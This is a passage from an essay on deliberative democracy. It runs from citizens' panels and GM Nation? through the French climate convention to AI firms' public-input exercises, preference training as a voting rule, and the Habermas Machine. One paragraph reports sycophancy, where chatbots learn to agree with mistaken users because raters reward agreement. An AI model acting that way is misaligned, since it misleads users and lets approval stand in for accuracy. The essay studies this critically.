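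Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, and concluded that such conferences help elected bodies to assess a technology but do not replace those bodies' own assessment. The Danish Board of Technology was well placed to help because it had regular contact with parliamentary committees. In other countries, museums, universities and campaign groups often convened the conferences, and Hendriks found little evidence that these affected policy. Shapiro asked why anyone should listen to a body that only gives advice. In Denmark, politicians sometimes listened because they already had a working relationship with the organisers. That relationship depended on the government, which dissolved the Board in 2011. A private foundation has continued its work.

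### Open meetings and recruited groups in "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government faced a real version of the ministry's problem when it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops, including oilseed rape, commercially. It commissioned reviews of the science and the economics, and sponsored a public debate called "GM Nation?". According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government promised to take lay views into account as well as those of its expert advisers.

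Anyone could join the open part of the debate. About 1,000 people attended six large meetings, which Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues observed for *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (2008). Participants received booklets with arguments on both sides but had no time to read them. They split into small groups, elected their own moderators and talked about whatever they liked. Local organisers held several hundred more meetings. People also returned 36,557 feedback forms. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, by the campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54 per cent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, while 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances.

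The organisers also recruited 77 people into ten discussion groups, excluding anyone who already knew a lot about the subject or was involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, and the members looked into the subject for themselves in the two weeks between meetings.

The recruited participants were less sure of their views than people at the open meetings. GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* reprints a summary by the debate's steering board, which reported that the recruited groups were anxious but uncertain, and more willing than people at the open meetings to believe that the technology had benefits. They wanted further tests and firm regulation before anyone grew the crops, but did not share the unconditional opposition of those at the open meetings. Most active participants in the open debate denied that the crops would help developing countries, while the recruited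 groups thought they would.

Independent evaluators commissioned a national survey as soon as the debate ended. It found 36 per cent opposed to genetically modified food and crops, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The survey and the feedback forms asked different questions, so the gap between the forms' 54 per cent and the survey's 36 per cent does not measure bias exactly. But observers at the open meetings had counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour, and the evaluators concluded that the debate had probably overstated outright opposition.

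An industry body went further, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms. The debate's chairman denied this. On an interest-based view, organised replies would still be useful because they show which groups care enough to act. However, they are poor evidence of how many people hold an opinion. The open meetings were more reliable on the general direction of public opinion, since the recruited groups also distrusted the government and the companies and wanted to delay commercial planting.

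Between their two meetings, the recruited groups grew more confident about medical benefits, but more concerned about almost every risk and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. This counts against the view, held by some officials, that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it.

But the exercise cannot show what made the groups change, because there were no similar groups that went without the two weeks of study. Members chose their own sources, which often included campaigners and companies, and a national argument was going on at the time. Sunstein's work on group polarisation also suggests that people who began slightly anxious would end up more so. The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised the organisers in *Nature* for using these groups to argue that the wider public was not very different from the activists.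 According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers then put less weight on that claim and more on the change in the groups' views.

The debate had no agreed link to the government's decision, and many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. Michael Meacher, a former environment minister, later told the Open University that the government had kept the exercise cheap because it "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". In March 2004 ministers rejected a general ban. They opposed commercial planting of the modified oilseed rape and beet but approved one type of maize with conditions, and its manufacturer soon withdrew it. Field trials had meanwhile found that the way the modified rape and beet were managed left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife. Ministers therefore had a scientific reason, independent of the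 debate, to refuse those crops.

### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

The French government gave its panel a much clearer promise. In 2019, after protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a convention of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. According to *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), a report by the think tank Terra Nova, Macron promised to send the citizens' most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

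The members of the French Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat met for seven sessions over more than eight months, and technical and legal experts helped them draft their measures. In June 2020 they submitted 149 proposals. The report as a whole won 95 per cent of votes cast (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020). According to Giraudet (2024), every proposal won at least 85 per cent except a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, which won 60 per cent. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* gives 76 per cent for a change to the constitution's preamble, so agreement may have been slightly less uniform than Giraudet's figures suggest.

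These majorities are only partly reassuring. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), which draws on observation of the debates, reports that the process heavily emphasized consensus and left little room for dissent. Elster, who trusted a divided vote more than a unanimous one, would have wanted to know how many members had kept their doubts to themselves. The members were also volunteers. Giraudet compares them with 1,003 respondents to an outside survey and finds that they held greener views than the public but were not noticeably more left-wing.

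Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, but the government's climate bill adopted them only in part. Natura Sciences reports that when the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Their highest mark for the government's response, 6.1, was for a plan to add climate protection to the first article of the constitution. That plan failed later that year because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. The members still gave 7.7 out of 10 to the idea that such conventions improve French democracy.

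The members' work had more influence than the first mark suggests. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the convention put ideas from outside the established debate on the political agenda, and that the government responded more to detailed recommendations. *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the members kept their freedom of choice while receiving help from experts and organisers, but that their consensus failed to produce significant support among the wider public.

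### Lafont's objection to deference

Cristina Lafont thinks a gap between a panel's views and the public's is a problem of principle. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she starts from the fact that discussion is meant to change the members' minds. If a panel agrees with what the public already thought, giving it power achieves little. If it disagrees, giving it power requires what Lafont calls blind deference, because everyone else must obey a conclusion they reject, based on a discussion they did not take part in.

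Lafont had already argued for the requirement behind this objection in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* She held that a decision must be justifiable to the people who have to comply with it, in a way that they can see for themselves, and that being correct is not enough. A theory that valued deliberation only for its correct answers would have to put the people who knew most in charge, and would favour democracy only if those people happened to be the whole community.

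Lafont argues that a panel can resemble the population without resembling any particular citizen, in reply to the common defence that panel members are people like everyone else. Suppose 90 of 150 members vote to license a crop and 60 vote against. An organic grower who was not on the panel learns that most informed people would probably support the licence, but not that she would, because given what she cares about, she might well have voted with the 60.

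### Fishkin and Landemore in defence of panels

James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, argues in *When the People Speak* (2009) that a democracy can't fully achieve political equality, deliberation and mass participation all at once. A referendum on the crop would give every adult an equal vote, but with millions voting, nobody would have much reason to study pollen. A random sample that spends a weekend on the subject keeps equality and deliberation but gives up mass participation. Fishkin thinks its conclusions show what the public would think under good conditions. They therefore deserve weight as a recommendation, but he doesn't claim they bind anyone.

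He also doubts that the opinions a panel would override are always real. In one American survey, about a third of respondents gave a view on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. People without time to study a question already take their opinions from parties, newspapers and friends, so it is hard to see why a balanced panel would be a worse guide.

Lafont can accept all this as a defence of advisory panels, but she replies that the informed public is hypothetical and that the actual people who must live with the decision have not yet considered the reasons. Cohen's test of possible agreement and Manin's demand for actual deliberation differed in the same way. Fishkin's evidence also depends on the briefing. If a second team of organisers prepared different materials and its panel reached the opposite conclusion, neither result could be taken as what the public would think.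 Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, adds that Fishkin's polls only record what people think of existing options, whereas the French members could write their own.

Landemore, who worked with Giraudet and colleagues on their study of the French convention, makes a bolder claim in *Open Democracy* (2020), which would let assemblies chosen by lot make laws. Elections tend to favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, so she thinks an elected parliament will never closely resemble the population, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve. Her best answer to Lafont is that voters already defer to members of parliament on thousands of questions the voters have never examined, so if deference makes a decision illegitimate, representative government is illegitimate too.

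Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati reply in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that elections give voters some control over the people they defer to. Voters choose representatives partly for their opinions and can vote them out, but they can do neither with the members of a panel. An equal chance of power is also different from equal power. If a country with 50 million adults drew a new assembly of 150 every year, a person with 60 years of adult life would have roughly a 1 in 5,600 chance of serving. Her vote gives her much less influence than a seat would, but she has it at every election.

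Landemore would make her assemblies answerable in other ways, with public sessions, regular rotation, contributions from outsiders and referendums on important questions. A referendum answers Lafont's objection most directly, but only by returning the final decision to the voters. The two therefore disagree most about panels whose decisions take effect without a referendum. Lafont has the stronger case there, because publicity lets an outvoted grower see what an assembly did but doesn't let her replace it.

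Lafont would still use panels to challenge majority opinion and to warn the public about neglected issues, provided that other people could consider the panels' reasons and reject them. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is close to this. Richards and Gastil (2015), in *Symbolic-Cognitive Proceduralism*, describe how 24 voters spend a week studying a ballot measure and write an analysis of it. The state publishes the analysis for all voters, who then decide on the measure. Voters who copy the panel's conclusion without reading its arguments are still deferring blindly, but the process doesn't require them to do so.

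### Whether outsiders accept a panel's decisions

Organised groups are often the first outsiders to object. Hendriks interviewed more than seventy people involved in policy and found that some, who were used to negotiating, disliked appearing before panels as witnesses because it reduced their control over the debate. Others thought public opinion was just the sum of what individuals already want, and could not see what a discussion among a few people added. In effect, these critics were defending the interest-based and aggregative conceptions of democracy.

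Most people know of a panel only secondhand. Richards and Gastil suggest that outsiders come to trust panels through news coverage and conversations with people who took part. But Hendriks reports that journalists sometimes wrote more about the novelty of a conference than about its subject, and few people will ever meet a member of a 14-person panel.

Researchers have tested how people outside a panel react to it with survey experiments, in which different people read different accounts of how a decision was made and then judge it. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran one with about 3,100 people in Belgium for *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, a mini-public tended to increase political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and to reduce support when the government adopted none. Participants only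 read a description of a panel, so the experiment does not show how long either effect would last after a real one.

Panels may have less of an advantage over referendums. In a field experiment in Swedish schools, Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson found that personal involvement did most to make students regard a decision as legitimate (*Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?*, 2012). A referendum extends that involvement from the members of a panel to every voter. But it is easier to see that one's vote matters in a class of students than in an electorate of millions.

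Whether people accept a decision usually depends more on whether they like it than on how it was made. Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Lindholm brought together many experiments, some with imagined decisions and some with real ones, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). Fair procedures increased acceptance, but liking the decision had by far the strongest influence. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found a similar pattern for citizens' panels when they surveyed 15 western European countries for *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected through Sortition* (2023). Support was highest among people who distrusted political elites and had little confidence in their own political competence, but it depended partly on whether respondents expected an assembly to produce policies they wanted.

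In experiments that Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien report in *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022), involving citizens made losers as well as winners regard the process as fairer. The findings above might suggest that panels do nothing for losers, but Werner and Marien argue that this conclusion often rests on comparing losers with winners instead of comparing losers under different processes. Suppose that winners rate the fairness of the process at 7 out of 10 and losers at 3 when parliament decides, and that the ratings are 8 and 4 when citizens take part. The gap is four points either way, but losers rate the process a point higher when citizens take part. Losers who rate a process more highly may still reject its result, so the experiments are limited evidence that they would consent.

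None of these experiments can settle the dispute between Lafont and Landemore. People in a survey judge a panel from a short description and cannot know whether a real organiser chose the witnesses fairly. Their judgement also changes with the outcome, but a panel that had the right to approve the crop would still have had it if the same discussion had ended in a ban. Anyone who says that a panel has authority because 70 per cent of respondents accept it assumes the aggregative view that counting opinions confers authority, which deliberative democrats reject.

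Low public acceptance doesn't prove that a method is wrong, either. Hendriks describes a Swiss project whose sponsors worried that the public would not regard random selection as legitimate, so they held town meetings to nominate the participants. If the sponsors were right, they had a good practical reason to avoid a lottery, but the public's doubts would not make a lottery less fair in Switzerland than in Denmark.

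## AI developers gather public input, 2022 to 2026

People who join a citizens' panel know they are helping to make a collective decision. AI companies also collect judgements from thousands of people who may not see their work that way. To train a chatbot, a company shows hired raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The raters' choices influence how the chatbot responds to everyone else.

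In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company first uses the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r(a) and r(b) are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If one answer scores a point higher, the rater has a 73 per cent chance of preferring it.

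The formula models every rater as an imperfect judge of the same underlying quality, so disagreement counts as error. That is reasonable if the raters are checking a sum. But if they want different things from a chatbot, a single score has to favour some of them over others, and training aggregates their preferences.

### The voting rule inside preference training

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on which voting rule this amounts to. If a company had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, the best-fitting scores would rank answers as the Borda count does, by how often raters preferred each one to another answer drawn at random. This follows because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. Otherwise, a small change in its score would improve the fit. The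 predicted rate rises with the score, so answers with higher actual rates have higher scores.

Suppose 100 people rate answers to a question about modified oilseed rape. Sixty prefer an answer that defends the crop, and 40 prefer one that sets out both sides, so the defence gets the higher score. The company then adds a clumsier version of the balanced answer, which all 100 people rank just below the original. The defence still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The balanced answer wins 40 per cent against the defence and 100 per cent against its clumsy copy, an average of 70 per cent. It now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about the crop or the first two answers.

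Voting theorists call nearly identical options clones. Clones matter more here than in elections because a language model can easily produce twenty versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

Many developers also simplify their data before training by recording only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. This changes the voting rule to Arthur Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the defence beats both balanced answers by 60 to 40 and comes first again. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore determine whether a chatbot defends the crop or sets out both sides.

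The survey also covers more realistic reward models, which can't score each answer separately because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, which violates Arrow's weak Pareto condition. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Pairwise choices also don't show how much people care. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps that detest each other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater instead of one can be enough to distinguish these cases under fairly mild assumptions.

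A chatbot can handle cycles more easily than a ministry deciding whether to license a crop, because the chatbot doesn't have to give the same answer every time. One alternative to reward models, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. For a cycle like the one among the 99 voters, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

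In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule openly. In one proposal, several people rank the answers to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before training begins. In another, the developer models how different kinds of people would rate an answer and combines the predicted ratings by a stated rule.

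How a company combines ratings affects whether raters have reason to be honest. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an answer at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the company takes the average, the result is 5, but the first rater can bring it down to 4, closer to her real opinion, by reporting 0. If the company takes the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports.

Conitzer and colleagues also ask who the voters should be. Developers have mostly recruited raters through online labour markets and contractors, which is convenient but gives no reason to think the raters represent the people a system affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the affected people elect representatives. Publishing the voting rule and the list of voters would let outsiders object to either. But raters would still have no say in which prompts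 they see, and somebody would still have to choose among several reasonable voting rules.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had developed a method that relies less on raters. In *constitutional AI*, a model compares answers using written principles, such as preferring the most respectful response. Anthropic's employees wrote the principles for Claude, drawing on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles instead. The project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles are easier for the public to understand and influence than older training methods.

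For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They also had to have some familiarity with generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, they had to have recently read about it and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the results more usable, but it excluded people who had never taken an interest in AI, even though AI would affect them too.

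Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, unintelligible or impossible to carry out through training, which left 275. One of the removed statements was that the AI should report illegal activity.

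To turn the votes into principles, the team used software that divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group agreed with a statement. About 89 per cent of all participants would have agreed, but the statement would score only 0.70 and miss the cut-off of 0.723. A less popular statement, with 86 per cent support in each group, would score 0.74 and pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how far the formula protected the smaller group.

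The team based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. It took the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 ideas, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. It wanted to stay close to a format it knew would work in training. Anthropic acknowledges that merging duplicates may have lost information about how many people held a view, and that the team was unsure whether merging them was the right choice.

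About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The process left out two statements for lack of agreement between the groups: that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Political theories of legitimacy exist to deal with this kind of disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

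To see what difference the public's principles made, the team trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions.

| Test | Model with public principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge, per cent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
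| Social stereotypes | Less biased on all nine dimensions | More biased on all nine dimensions |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. The publicly trained model was more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. Nobody had a direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the results show that the public's principles changed the model, but not that it behaves as the public wanted.

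The process was mostly aggregative, although Anthropic calls it online deliberation. Participants could read one another's statements, which might give them new ideas, but they could not ask one another for reasons, answer objections or question an expert. The results record how many people agreed, but not why. Someone who wanted balanced answers because she distrusted AI companies would have cast the same vote as someone who wanted them because he thought both sides were usually right. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective result.

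### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI began by paying other people to design methods for gathering public input. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024). The winners' projects included video discussions, public audits of models and mathematical guarantees of representation. Landemore was one of the programme's advisers.

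VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that many teams found that opinions changed from day to day, and had trouble reaching people across digital and cultural divides. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that people regarded a process as more trustworthy or legitimate when it combined AI with other steps, such as a final vote. Rappler adds that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Both findings concern perceived legitimacy. In the same project, 85 per cent of participants supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be expanded and updated as AI developed, but people who disagree completely about the policy's content could all support that clause.

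OpenAI later asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the document, and adopted changes where they did not. This is one of the clearer cases of public input changing a company's rules, although OpenAI chose what to ask and decided which changes to make.

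Meta came closer to the discursive conception. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, to run community forums based on Deliberative Polling. The first, in December 2022, brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that sounded human or drew on earlier conversations, as long as users knew.

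In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a similar forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases for their users. It ran the forum jointly with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Participants in the United States and India were more willing to let agents handle low-risk tasks than high-stakes ones. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product, but the companies may still share interests.

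It is as hard to trace these forums' effect on products as it was to trace the effect of Denmark's consensus conferences on laws. If a chatbot tells users that it remembers old conversations, its designers may have listened to a forum, followed privacy law or copied a competitor.

### Consultation and transferred power

None of these exercises was a negotiation. Huang and colleagues point out that the people whose writing trained the models have had no meaningful say in how those models turn out. Someone with an interest-based view would want these people, along with users and workers, to have representatives who could withhold something the company needed. Survey participants can offer only their approval, and they give it before the company has promised anything in return.

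Critics can therefore argue that the companies gain legitimacy while giving up little control. A company chooses the question, the participants and the time, and then decides which answers to accept. It can also ask about matters where it doesn't much mind the result. The exercises described here dealt with how chatbots and agents should behave, not with whether a company should build a more capable system. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that their experiment might distract people from decisions about how companies are run and governed, or lead them to think that the same method would suit those decisions.

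The strongest defence of imperfect trials is that companies and the public both need practice. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that companies, the organisations that run democratic processes for them and the public all have to learn gradually, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. On this view, an imperfect trial teaches organisers how to recruit people and engineers how to use the results. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it learned only during the project that its training prompts did not suit some of the public's principles and that its early models apologised when a user typed "hey".

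Calling these exercises practice is a good defence only if the companies later share some power. Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to show whether companies do so. The table applies these levels to the ministry and its crop.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What it would mean for the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The ministry decides alone |
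| 1 | Informs the decision | The ministry asks a panel for advice when it wishes, and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The panel writes the licence conditions, which the ministry can change only on grounds it set out beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel decides, and the ministry cannot overrule it |
| 4 | Starts automatically | Every application for a new crop triggers a binding panel |
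| 5 | Governs the system itself | Citizens' bodies also decide when to hold panels and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1, though they report that Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. OpenAI's survey also meets their definition of level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by publishing, before anyone voted, its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements. This would have taken little effort and let outsiders check whether the company had followed its criteria.

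A higher level does not make a process more democratic in every respect, and a binding vote by a poorly informed panel might be worse than good advice. Ovadya and colleagues put the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at level 4, but the board is a body of appointed experts and was not designed to represent the public. They therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether outsiders trust the result.

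Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, and the paper addresses part of its case to companies. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes would harm companies less than late compliance with regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. A critic could take this as confirmation that companies will use public input to keep regulators away. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are slow, may be undemocratic themselves and cannot control a technology that crosses borders. They also want regulators to use the same methods. This is a reasonable argument for doing both, but a company's voluntary process still lacks even a weak regulator's power to act against the company's wishes.

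### Whether public input can justify imposing values

Even if a company transferred real power to a representative group, the group's decisions might not justify imposing its values on everyone who uses the system. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine this problem for the choice of norms that an AI system follows. They start from the premise that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer. They argue that a company therefore cannot defend its norms by proving them correct, but that democratic input could provide a political justification instead.

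They imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. To argue that only democratic input could make such a refusal legitimate, someone would have to establish four claims:

- The people who set the norms can coerce users through the assistant.
- That coercion would be unjustified without some special justification.
- A democratic process can supply the justification.
- Experts choosing the norms could not avoid the problem in another way.

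Steingrüber and Baum think all four are open to challenge. A user who can easily go to a butcher or switch to another assistant is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan shop. She might be coerced if everyone had to use the same assistant to buy food. A government could therefore prevent the coercion by keeping several differently designed systems on the market, regardless of who chose their norms.

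The claim that coercion needs justifying is also in tension with the starting point of deep moral uncertainty, because anyone that uncertain about what is right can't simply assume that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest in reply that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others.

The third claim raises a problem similar to Fabienne Peter's dilemma about equality. A democratic process needs rules, such as one vote each or a right to speak, and some of the people affected may reject those rules. If the process is meant to justify norms that people disagree about, its organisers can't take its own norms for granted. Another problem is practical. People who disagree deeply may agree only on vague principles, and somebody has to add detail before an AI system can follow them. In the public constitution, for example, the statements about liberty and the common good failed,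 so the model had to settle conflicts between the two without those statements.

On the fourth claim, experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule multiplies the value each moral theory gives an action by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds up the results. Suppose experts give a 30 per cent probability to a theory on which helping a user buy meat does 10 units of harm, and 70 per cent to one on which refusing does 2 units. Helping has an expected harm of 3 units and refusing 1.4, so the assistant should refuse. The calculation assumes that different theories measure harm in the same units, which is hard to defend. A user might also ask why the experts' probabilities should count for more than hers.

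Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public should choose the norms alone, and favour a mixture of the two with safeguards against monopoly. They also argue that training methods such as human feedback and constitutional AI are used only to implement norms, not to choose them, since either experts or the public could supply the data. They are right that either group could supply the data, but when the people who supply it disagree, the training method has to resolve the disagreement, and the results on the Borda count show that different methods do this differently.

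Their point about alternatives applies less well to severe risks than to consumer choices. A person who dislikes how an assistant behaves can use another one. If someone uses a badly protected system to attack a hospital, the patients cannot avoid the harm by switching chatbots, and may never have used one. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on people who cannot opt out, and their examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release. The case for public authority is therefore stronger on such questions than on chatbot behaviour, which companies have mostly asked the public about.

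### When the aggregated preferences are wrong

A fair process can still produce bad instructions for an AI system. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences at all, because even sincere and consistent preferences can lead a society into dysfunction. Their best evidence is *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to agree with mistaken users. Raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree with users. Hiring better raters helps only up to a point, because people judging a subject they don't know well are likely to be impressed by long, confident answers.

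Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Developers could test accuracy against events instead of approval, for instance by comparing a model's forecasts with what happened. Honesty has to be a limit rather than one goal among several, because otherwise a system might learn to exaggerate a medicine's benefits to keep patients taking it. Within these limits, different systems could still reflect different cultures and values.

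This objection is persuasive about facts. If most raters share a misconception about how far pollen travels, adding more raters will make the chatbot more reliably wrong, as the jury theorem predicts. But the objection applies more to votes on answers than to votes on principles. Kazeev and Phan accept that people say they want accurate and honest AI, even though they often reward something else in the moment. Anthropic's participants said the same when they voted for objectivity, and they approved a principle that the model should avoid giving information without high confidence that it was valid. Asking people what standards they want may therefore avoid some of the errors from asking which answer they like.

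The floor is harder to defend as objective. Kazeev and Phan include respect for law in it because predictable rules make large-scale cooperation possible, and they would forbid an AI system to help with a bribe even where bribery is normal. Most people would probably agree. But they also admit that some laws are unjust and some governments require false statements, and they accept that developers must sometimes choose between obeying and leaving a country. Developers can't use accuracy tests to make that choice, and either option is unfair to users who had no say in it.

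## AI systems that mediate or stand in for discussion, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's participants could vote on one another's statements but not discuss them. A discussion needs a chair, a shared time and groups small enough for everyone to speak, so it is hard to extend to thousands of people. Some researchers have tried to overcome this by having language models draft a group's common position or even argue on a person's behalf.

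### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", which hears each party in private and then proposes something all of them might accept. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

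Suppose five people use it to discuss whether the ministry should license the modified oilseed rape. A round takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. In the experiments, opinions averaged 65 words.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 statements, based on what that person wrote.
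4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a criticism of the chosen statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

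The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements. Sixteen statements make 120 pairs, each with five predicted votes. A statement that beats all the others wins. If three statements form a cycle, as the ban, the licence and free sale did among the 99 voters, the rule ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. Near-copies of a statement don't change the result, unlike under the Borda count, where the clumsy copy reversed the ranking of chatbot answers.

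The Habermas Machine, named after a theorist of public reasoning, depends on elections, most of them simulated. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay by researchers close to the project, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. These votes take the place of the exchange in which Habermas expected people to answer one another, rather than coming at the end of it.

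### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 British residents. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, and saw no difference in how well they included the minority's. The machine's advantage over these amateur mediators was modest, and a professional might have done better.

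The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version about two thirds of the time. This preference might only have reflected the effort participants had put in, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the revised statements that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

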